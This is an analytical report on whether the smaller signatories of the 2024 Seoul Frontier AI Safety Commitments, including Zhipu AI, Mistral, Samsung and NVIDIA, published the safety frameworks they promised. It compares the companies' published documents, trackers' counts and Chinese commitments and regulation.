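# Whether the smaller signatories of the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments kept their promises

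## What the companies promised in Seoul, and who the smaller signatories are

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about the most serious harms that advanced AI models might cause or help people cause. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and sixteen companies had signed. The summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed a few days before the Paris meeting. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will deal with severe risks from its models.

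The two governments were proud of the number and geographic spread of the signatories. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), led with a Chinese company and an Emirati research institute. Some of the best-known laboratories already had safety frameworks, so much of what the agreement could add depended on the companies that had none.

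### What the text requires

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial September 2024 copy of the text, made before the last four companies joined. In the opening paragraph, the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier AI models responsibly, in line with eight numbered commitments, and to show how they have done so by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. That summit opened on 10 February 2025, so the original signatories had a little under nine months.

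The eight commitments fall under three outcomes: companies manage their risks, they are accountable for doing so, and outsiders can see enough of it.

| Outcome | No. | What each company promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | I | Assess the risks of its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards; explain how it chose them; check whether a model has crossed them or is close |
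| | III | Explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying the model |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of the above |
| 2. Accountability | VI | Adhere to I–V, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources |
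| 3. Transparency | VII | Tell the public how it is implementing I–VI, with some exceptions, and share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government |
| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework |

(Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it.)

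Besides these core commitments, the companies affirm a looser list of current good practices, including testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and sound. The text also allows a company to change its approach as the science changes, if it publicly explains the change and its reasons.

The commitments do not define "severe risks", which is odd because so much depends on the phrase. Other documents from the time suggest what it meant. At the end of the summit, the UK government announced that 27 nations would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including the risk of AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic (2023) had earlier put rough figures on what it called catastrophic risk: thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an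 AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

The commitments set no penalties and give no outside body the job of judging whether a company has complied, so they depend mostly on the public comparing companies. When they were announced, the UK government quoted Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, who welcomed them and added that other regulation would have to accompany them. It also quoted Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

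### Clauses open to dispute

In the commitments, "model" always means a frontier model, a highly capable general-purpose model that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition includes no benchmark score, amount of computing power or date, and the most advanced models keep changing, so a model that qualified in May 2024 could be well behind a year later. A company that builds modest models for phones or office software can therefore argue that it has no frontier model, and hence no risks to assess or thresholds to set.

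That argument is defensible as a reading of commitments I to VI, but it is a weaker excuse for publishing nothing. The companies signed in their own names, as developers of "their frontier AI models and systems", and the UK government announced that they would "each publish" a framework unless they had already done so. A signatory that thought it had no frontier models could have said so in a page or two and explained what would change its mind.

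Commitment IV contains the strongest wording in the document. A company may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below its thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies above commercial pressure. But the promise is only as strong as the thresholds, which the company writes with contributions from its home government and other trusted actors "as appropriate". The company also runs the assessment and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A company that sets its threshold very high, or words it loosely, has promised to stop in circumstances that may never arise or that nobody could recognise. However, a note at the end requires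 that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a threshold too vague to test does not meet the commitments.

Commitment VII says a company need not make public anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company itself decides what meets that test. It should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, but the public cannot see whether it has. This makes the later evidence harder to interpret, because a company that has published no test results may have run no tests, or may have run many and told only its government. The exemption applies to transparency about how a company carries out the commitments. The duty to publish a framework is set out separately in the opening paragraph, so commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for a missing framework,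 though it can explain a thin one.

### Who signed

Six of the original sixteen signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other ten came from six countries. Amazon, IBM and Inflection AI are American, Cohere is Canadian, and Mistral AI is French. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body, are from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu AI (Zhipu.ai on the official list) was the only Chinese company.

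The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official web page for the commitments, records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. They were Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, described Magic as a Californian company that pursues artificial general intelligence by automating research and programming, and NVIDIA as mainly a maker of the chips on which AI models run. MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese developers of language models. The Paris summit, and with it the original deadline, was three days away. For Magic that was no great difficulty, since it had a policy in print already: METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) mentioned it the previous August. (METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

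The "smaller signatories" are the fourteen companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. "Smaller" refers to a company's standing as a developer of the most capable models, not its revenue or workforce. Amazon, Samsung and IBM are enormous companies, but Amazon is known chiefly for retail and cloud computing, Samsung for electronics and IBM for business computing. The documents Samsung and IBM produced are consistent with this standing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what the signatories have published, includes a Samsung framework for on-device AI (models that run on the user's own hardware) and an IBM summary of existing governance practices.

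Amazon is the hardest to place, and could reasonably go in the other group. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists it among seven leading AI companies that made an earlier set of voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and Amazon's own framework refers to its frontier models. Inflection AI was also one of the seven, but its standing in the industry has since changed.

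The fourteen signatories had differing concerns. In his statement for the UK government's press release, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, listed misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop as the most pressing, which are quite different from the risk of weapons of mass destruction. Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute said that the institute was committed to releasing its language models openly. For a developer that does this, safety depends almost entirely on the decision before release, because it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. Commitment III singles out security for unreleased weights, which protects such a model only until its release.

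The Seoul AI Business Pledge is separate from the Seoul commitments. Fourteen companies, eight of which also signed the commitments, joined the pledge on 22 May 2024. The pledge, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), does not require companies to publish a safety framework.

### What goes into a safety framework

The Seoul text lists the duties a framework should cover but provides no template. Researchers and companies have since described the usual contents, and their lists differ mostly in how they group them. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) has three core areas: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, has five components and matches them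 to the numbered Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine recurring elements in the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

Suppose, for example, that a company worries that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Before each release, it recruits volunteers with only school biology and asks them to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. Half may use the model and half only a search engine. If the group with the model completes twice as many steps correctly, the model has reached the company's threshold. The company must then not release the model until its filters block 99 per cent of test requests for such help and hired specialists have tried and failed to steal the weights. If it cannot meet both conditions, it neither releases the model nor trains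 it further. A safety officer who reports to the board rather than the head of sales makes the final decision.

The *risk category* here is biological weapons. Other common categories are cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could bring on every other danger sooner. The doubled score is a *capability threshold*, a stated level of dangerous ability that requires specified safeguards. The *safeguards* are the filters and the protection of the weights. The *condition for stopping* is the rule against release and further training. *Governance* covers the officer, the reporting line, any outside checks and the procedure for changing the framework.

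An if-then rule connects the parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes it in terms borrowed from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One measure tracks how dangerous the model is, and a second tracks how well the safeguards work. When the first reaches a set level, the second must reach a matching level, and the company should be able to explain why that match keeps the remaining risk below the most it is willing to accept. It should decide all this in advance. Aviation learned much of its safety practice from accidents, but some of the harms from AI could be irreversible, and a dangerous ability may appear in a model before anyone expects it.

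Real thresholds are seldom as exact as the invented one. In the version that METR quotes, one of Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has to judge how much help is significant. A framework also doesn't have to use capability thresholds. Under the Seoul text, companies can define thresholds through estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where the model will be used, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that approaches other than its own may satisfy the commitments. A framework with an unfamiliar design therefore deserves to be read on its own terms before anyone marks it as a failure.

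Three signatories had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) released a first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented Google DeepMind's framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), these documents inspired the commitments, so a smaller signatory that followed the Seoul text closely would produce a similar framework even without having read them.

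## Which companies had published a framework by the Paris summit

The Seoul text set a deadline, so punctuality is the easiest part of the promise to check. A company published its framework on time if, by 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, it had released a public document that deals with severe risks and not only with everyday concerns such as privacy or bias. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the same deadline.

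A company can pass all three of these tests with a bad framework, because passing doesn't require clear thresholds or adequate safeguards.

### The fourteen companies

The first ten companies in the table signed in May 2024 and the last four on 7 February 2025. A date given as "by" a certain month means that METR had mentioned or linked to the document by then, though the company may have published it earlier.

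| Company | Document | Date | About severe risks? | On time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 | Yes | Very probably |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Announced 11 February 2025 | Partly | Borderline |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | AI Safety and Governance Framework | By March 2025 | No, in METR's view | No |
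| Inflection AI | None | | | No |
| Mistral AI | None | | | No |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework (on-device AI) | By March 2025 | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | | | No |
| Zhipu AI | None | | | No |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By August 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | None | | | No |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025, very probably after the summit opened | Yes, among other risks | Very probably not |
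| 01.AI | None | | | No |

In March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a framework: the six leading laboratories, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Naver, Magic and NVIDIA. Magic and NVIDIA signed the commitments late, so four of the original ten smaller signatories had published a framework. Of the other six, IBM and Samsung had published something else, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. Two more late signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI, had also published nothing. Of all fourteen smaller signatories, six had therefore published a framework, two had published something else and six had published nothing.

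However, METR counted documents without checking them against the deadline. Three of the original ten companies had published a framework by then (Amazon, G42 and Naver), or four if Cohere is judged leniently.

### Dates for Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Naver

Naver was the first of the four to publish a framework, within weeks of signing and about eight months before the deadline. According to METR's summary, the risks it covers include loss of control and help with biochemical weapons. The other three frameworks came out much later, in quick succession. *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* (Cabral, 2025) reported G42's launch in the Emirati newspaper The National on 6 February, four days before the summit.

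The best clue to when Amazon published its framework is the PDF's file name, which contains "2-7" and "final-2-9". In American notation these are 7 and 9 February, presumably the dates of two late drafts. The year must be 2025, because the framework's opening paragraph cites the Seoul commitments and METR was linking to the file by March 2025. A final draft on 9 February would have left Amazon one day to publish by the deadline. The file name does not prove that Amazon did so, but a company that finishes a document just before a deadline usually intends to meet it.

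It is harder to tell whether Cohere met the deadline. Cohere (2025) announced its framework on 11 February, the second day of the summit and a day after the deadline, but the PDF may have been online sooner. METR's list seems to run roughly in order of publication, and Cohere's framework appears between G42's and Amazon's, which would put it between 6 and 10 February. A day's delay matters very little in any case, and it would be unreasonable to treat Cohere and Mistral AI alike just because both missed the deadline.

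The risks that Cohere's framework covers raise a more serious doubt about whether it should count. In the announcement, the company presented the framework as part of its Seoul commitments but also wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks". METR lists the risks covered as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Malware can do enormous damage, but most of these are not the kind of mass-casualty risk that the other frameworks address. METR still counts the document as a frontier safety policy. If a stricter reader excluded it, only three of the original ten companies would have published on time, whatever the exact date of the PDF.

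### Samsung and IBM

Samsung and IBM each responded to the Seoul commitments with a document that has "framework" in its title. METR mentions both in a footnote to its March 2025 comparison, as "similar documents in response to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", but excludes them from the twelve it compares.

METR excludes IBM because the company summarised its existing practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". Those practices may well be good, since a company that sells AI to banks and hospitals needs procedures for bias, privacy and reliability, and those procedures protect people. But the Seoul commitments also asked each company to define a level of danger it would refuse to accept and to plan for a model that reached it. A summary of existing practices would meet that request only if the company already had such a plan.

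Samsung's case is closer. Its document is a safety framework, but only for on-device AI. A model that has to fit into a phone's memory and run on its battery is usually much smaller than the models that run in data centres, so it is unlikely to be a frontier model. Samsung could argue that it has written a framework for the models it makes, which is a reasonable position and more informative than publishing nothing. But the Seoul promise concerned frontier models, and Samsung's framework does not cover what the company would do if it built a large model to run on servers. A paragraph about that possibility would have resolved most of the problem.

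METR's distinction between documents that count as frameworks and those that don't is less clear than its list suggests. METR includes Cohere's framework, which concentrates on risks to business customers, but leaves out IBM's because it describes ordinary governance. The distinction is defensible, because Cohere wrote about risks that arise from its models' capabilities and tied the result to the Seoul commitments. But METR would have had to exclude both if it had applied the severe-risk test strictly, or include both if it had gone by titles. METR says that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance.

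### Magic and NVIDIA

Magic's policy was about six months old when the company signed. It counts because the UK government had exempted companies that already had a framework. METR lists four dangers that the policy covers: cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there. In the March 2025 comparison, METR found seven of its nine common elements in Magic's policy, more than in most of the other smaller signatories' frameworks.

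However, the policy left much of the work for later. Magic described its capability levels as illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests with experts before it deployed frontier coding models. In the November 2024 edition of its comparison, METR therefore treated the policy as a promise not to deploy such models without first testing them for dangerous capabilities, and mentioned it in a footnote rather than alongside the three full frameworks. Because the policy came first, Magic's case is evidence that a company complied with the Seoul commitments, but not that the commitments changed what it did. The same is true of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

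NVIDIA signed three days before the summit and very probably published its framework after the summit had begun. An early version of METR's list includes Amazon's framework, which Amazon was still finishing around 9 February, but puts NVIDIA among seven signatories without one. METR had added NVIDIA's framework by the March comparison, so NVIDIA was between a few days and seven weeks late.

How much blame that deserves depends on how one reads the deadline for companies that joined at the last minute. The commitments made no separate provision for latecomers, and MLex reported on the day they signed that signatories were expected to share their efforts before the summit. Taken literally, this gave NVIDIA, MiniMax and 01.AI one weekend. A company that knows it is about to sign can start early, but a weekend is too short to write a serious safety framework, so NVIDIA's delay of a few weeks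 is easy to forgive.

NVIDIA's document partly meets the Seoul commitments. It lists cyberattacks, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale as potential risks of frontier models, and lets the risk categories vary with a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. That is enough to pass the severe-risk test. But METR found only three of the nine elements it looks for: security for model weights, safeguards at deployment, and a policy on updates. It found no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment. The lack of capability thresholds does not necessarily breach the commitments, because the Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds. The lack of halting conditions is a bigger problem, because commitment IV is largely about when to stop.

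### The Midas Project's report card

The Midas Project, an American technology watchdog, covered the original sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The tracker compared what each company had made public with the parts of the Seoul promise. Unlike METR's list, it also gave each company a letter grade for the quality of its policy as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented.

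In a press release of 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies had fallen short on at least one component, naming Meta, xAI and Mistral AI as examples. It gave six companies an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. It also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, though it credited several, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing the risks that safety experts worry about most.

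The press release gives no grade for any smaller signatory, but it reports that ten companies fell short, which means six did not. Meta and xAI were among the ten, so at most four of the six were leading laboratories and at least two were smaller signatories. By this measure, those smaller signatories did better than two of the best-known companies in the industry.

By METR's classification, six of the original sixteen companies had no framework for severe risks: the four that published nothing, plus IBM and Samsung. These may well be the six that received F grades, but this isn't certain, because a published framework can be bad enough for an F, and a grader might have given IBM or Samsung some credit for effort.

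The grades are one organisation's opinion, and another grader could reasonably have given higher ones. The count of missing components is more useful for judging compliance, but it also depends on how much detail a grader requires to count a component as fulfilled.

### Why the published counts differ

METR classified ten of the original sixteen companies as having published a framework, while The Midas Project classified ten of the sixteen as having fallen short. Both can be true because the groups overlap. The two counts add up to twenty, so at least four of the sixteen companies must have published a framework and still fallen short, including Meta and xAI.

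Counts also differ in which companies they cover. METR's total of twelve includes Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the original sixteen signatories, so it should be given out of twenty rather than sixteen. Totals also depend on which doubtful documents are included. METR counted xAI's framework while it was still a draft. Including IBM's and Samsung's documents as well would raise the total for the original sixteen from ten to twelve, so a generous count for March 2025 could correctly give twelve of sixteen.

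The evidence does not support another claim in circulation, that twelve of the sixteen companies had published a framework by December 2024. The November 2024 edition of METR's report listed three full frameworks, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a policy from Magic, which was not yet a signatory. METR left out Naver's framework, perhaps because it was looking for policies with a full set of elements. Adding Naver brings the total to four of the sixteen.

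Even if METR overlooked some frameworks, twelve signatories could not have published one by December 2024. Four had still published nothing by March 2025, and Amazon, Cohere and G42 published in February 2025. Seven therefore had no framework in December 2024, and at most nine did, assuming IBM, Samsung, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had all published by then. The claim of twelve probably comes from applying METR's later total to the wrong date and the wrong group of companies.

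### After the deadline

Almost none of the companies that missed the summit deadline published a framework afterwards, though a late one would have been much better than none. By December 2025, ten months after the summit, NVIDIA was the only smaller signatory that METR had reclassified as having a framework. METR's descriptions of IBM and Samsung had not changed.

METR's list also records revisions to the frameworks. By then it showed updates by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none by Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver or NVIDIA. Ten months is not long for a policy to go without an update, and the yearly review that Amazon had promised was not yet due. But Amazon had also promised to update its framework as needed when the technology developed significantly, and the models had changed a good deal in those months.

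The six signatories with nothing on METR's list in December 2025 were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only three days before the Paris summit, but by December that no longer excused their absence from the list.

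## Signatories that published no framework: Zhipu AI and others

In spring 2026 Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, acknowledged that it had not published a safety framework. It did so in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of leading AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute sent out the survey on 20 April, fourteen months after the Seoul deadline. It asked signatories about progress on their frameworks, and Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote that answer, including the "yet", so choosing it did not commit Zhipu to publishing a framework later.

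Zhipu had answered the same question differently a year earlier, when it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) "Published & Implementation in progress", as OpenAI and xAI did. That earlier answer was probably wrong. METR found no framework from Zhipu in March or December 2025, and a company has little reason to withdraw a framework and then deny having published one.

It may have been an honest mistake. The survey offered four answers, one for companies that had published nothing and three for companies at different stages of carrying out a published framework. None exactly fitted a company that was already putting an internal document into practice. Zhipu also reported in 2025 that it had a written policy of notifying a regulator, though not the public, if tests showed that a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. If that is accurate, Zhipu has at least part of an unpublished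 framework, because it can't follow the policy without a threshold. However, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it.

Zhipu has come closest to explaining why it published no framework in its answers to a related question, about plans for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) safe and controllable. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. In 2026 it again reported an unpublished plan, this time explaining that the field was developing rapidly and that many uncertainties remained about the solutions. Neither answer was about the Seoul framework, and neither would be a good reason for not publishing one, because the Seoul commitments ask companies to set thresholds in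 advance and allow them to make changes later.

Zhipu also has enough money to produce a framework. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026. It was the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, and by mid-July its market value was about $65 billion. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was only $105 million, but that is enough to pay a few people to write a policy. Naver, another signatory, published its framework within weeks of signing.

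### The other five companies

The Future of Life Institute had found no public framework from Mistral AI when it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. In its report, the institute describes Mistral's leaders as consistently playing down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismissing them. If that is right, Mistral may have published no framework because it thinks doing so is pointless, although that makes its decision to sign harder to understand.

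For MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, the main evidence is METR's list from December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, in the version presented at a June 2026 conference, also says that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but it relies partly on METR's list. Any of the four could have published a framework in 2026. MLex described MiniMax as a developer of language models and character-based chatbots, and 01.AI as a specialist in open-source language models founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive.

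METR's list does not include reasons why the six companies published no framework, so any explanation is an inference. Three of the six are Chinese and the others are French, American and Emirati, so Chinese politics or law can explain at most half of the cases.

### Whether the models are frontier AI

The Seoul commitments cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models could argue that none of them require a framework. Zhipu has not used this argument to explain its lack of a framework, though it came close in 2025 when it said its models were not yet AGI.

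Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and combined the results of many tests into one estimate of ability. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, it was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By this measure, Zhipu was about six months behind the American leaders overall and about four months behind on cyber tasks.

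CAISI's individual results, given here as percentages, show how much the gap depends on the task.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on part of a web browser | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
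| SMT 2025: competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 keeps up with the best models in science and mathematics, but those models all score above 90 per cent, so the tests no longer separate them well. It is clearly behind in software and cyber tasks, where the tests are harder. On a strict reading of "match or exceed", GLM-5.2 is not a frontier model, so the defence succeeds.

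Zhipu's own marketing would make it hard for the company to argue publicly that it is too far behind to need a safety framework, though. When it launched GLM-5.2, Zhipu claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it very close to the best publicly available models. CAISI thought this too generous, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI had written.

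The strict reading is also absurd because it would never require a framework from a company that always stayed six months behind the frontier, however dangerous its models became. GLM-5.2 is about as capable as a model released nineteen months after the May 2024 Seoul summit. If the signatories were worried then about what the next generations of models could do, they were worried about models as capable as GLM-5.2.

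One good argument for developers that trail the leaders is that defenders get a few months to find and repair software flaws with the leaders' models before a comparable open-weight model arrives. But CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, a weakness the leading closed models don't have. A framework should explain judgements such as whether a four-month delay makes up for the loss of control over who uses the model and how.

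The defence may be stronger for the other five companies, for which there is no comparable measurement. Even Mistral's inclusion in the Future of Life Institute's index is weak evidence of how capable its models are, because the institute wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. But a company can write a framework before it has a frontier model. Magic did, and promised to test for dangerous capabilities before deploying one. METR has drafted an example for such companies, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*.

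### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, organised the commitments. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and, according to the Future of Life Institute, Zhipu. The commitments were updated in July 2025, when five more companies signed.

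Zhipu could therefore argue that it has made an equivalent promise in China. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concluded from their shared language that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The comparison below draws on his account and on the clauses that the Future of Life Institute and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quote.

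| Seoul commitment | Nearest Chinese promise | Match |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Assess safety before public release and keep testing throughout the model's life; since July 2025, also strengthen assessment of misuse in "frontier fields" | Close |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | None described | Missing |
| III. Apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, and protect unreleased weights | Fix vulnerabilities promptly, protect data and infrastructure, and take suitable safety measures for open-source projects | Partial, with no threshold to meet |
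| IV. Set out what happens at a threshold, up to stopping | Remedy risks promptly | Weak, with no promise to stop |
| V and VI. Invest in this work and assign responsibility for it | Set up organisational structures for security and do more basic research on risks | Close |
| VII. Tell the public and trusted actors how the company is complying | Be open about models' capabilities, limitations and risks | Partial |
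| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play | None described | Missing |
| Opening paragraph: publish a safety framework | None described | Missing |

The Chinese commitments cover much of the daily work of AI safety, and in places they go further than the Seoul text. Singer notes that they contain fuller data and infrastructure security requirements and a specific promise about open-source projects, which matters a great deal for companies such as Zhipu and DeepSeek that release their model weights. But he describes the Seoul commitments as fundamentally about red lines, meaning levels of danger that a company will not cross, and about what it will do when it reaches one. The Chinese commitments contain no equivalent. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy and did not want to appear to overregulate it.

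A company could satisfy every Chinese clause in the table without publishing a framework or setting a threshold. An expert who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute dismissed such pledges as "generic and used only as a reference".

Zhipu arguably still has reason to take the domestic promise more seriously than the foreign one. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank that announced the domestic commitments, belongs to the industry ministry. Singer also points out that recommendations and a joint pledge from the same alliance, in 2019 and 2020, became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that neglects the domestic commitments may one day have to answer to its own government, while the worst it can expect for neglecting the Seoul commitments is criticism from foreign non-profits.

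The Chinese commitments might explain Zhipu's priorities, but they do not release it from its Seoul promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese commitments, so they broke no Seoul promise by not publishing a framework. Zhipu signed both, and the Seoul text does not allow a company to substitute another pledge. The case for substitution is even weaker for MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the Seoul commitments about two months after the Chinese ones appeared and would have had no reason to do so if they had thought the Chinese ones were enough.

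### What Chinese regulation requires

China regulates AI more than most countries do, and a Chinese company might reasonably feel that it has already explained itself to the authorities. The main binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, date from August 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they require providers of models that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register the models with the authorities and pass a security assessment before release. That is a real outside check, which the Seoul commitments don't provide.

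The assessment mostly covers other things, though. To pass, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is fair, transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard of April 2025 sets detailed tests for these goals, covering 31 categories of risk in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability of service. A model that passes all these tests could still be very good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

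Chinese policy documents discuss severe risks, but mainly in the ones that don't bind companies. A national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. This guidance covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Another guidance document sets out how providers should prepare for AI emergencies, which it divides into four levels of severity. The Future of Life Institute mentions a voluntary risk-management standard that lists the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among its sources of risk. It also notes that Shanghai and Shenzhen have binding rules requiring prior assessment of high-risk systems, but that these do not apply directly to Zhipu.

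*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that Chinese regulators make frontier developers assess catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks. This suggests that existing rules do not already require them to do so. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel criticized leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks from highly advanced AI.

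Chinese companies also have a template suited to their own country. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines", early warnings that call for extra protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes it easier for people to obtain and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework names tests developers can use to check for this. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI could have adapted this document with fairly little effort, and it would have given them the thresholds that the domestic commitments lack.

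### A framework that only a regulator sees

Mistral has a different regulator, the European Union, whose AI Act places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that a company following the Code has to establish a safety and security framework before it puts such a model on the market. A company that doesn't follow the Code must demonstrate equivalent compliance another way. If any of Mistral's models poses systemic risk under the Act, the company should therefore have something very like a safety framework, whether or not it is public.

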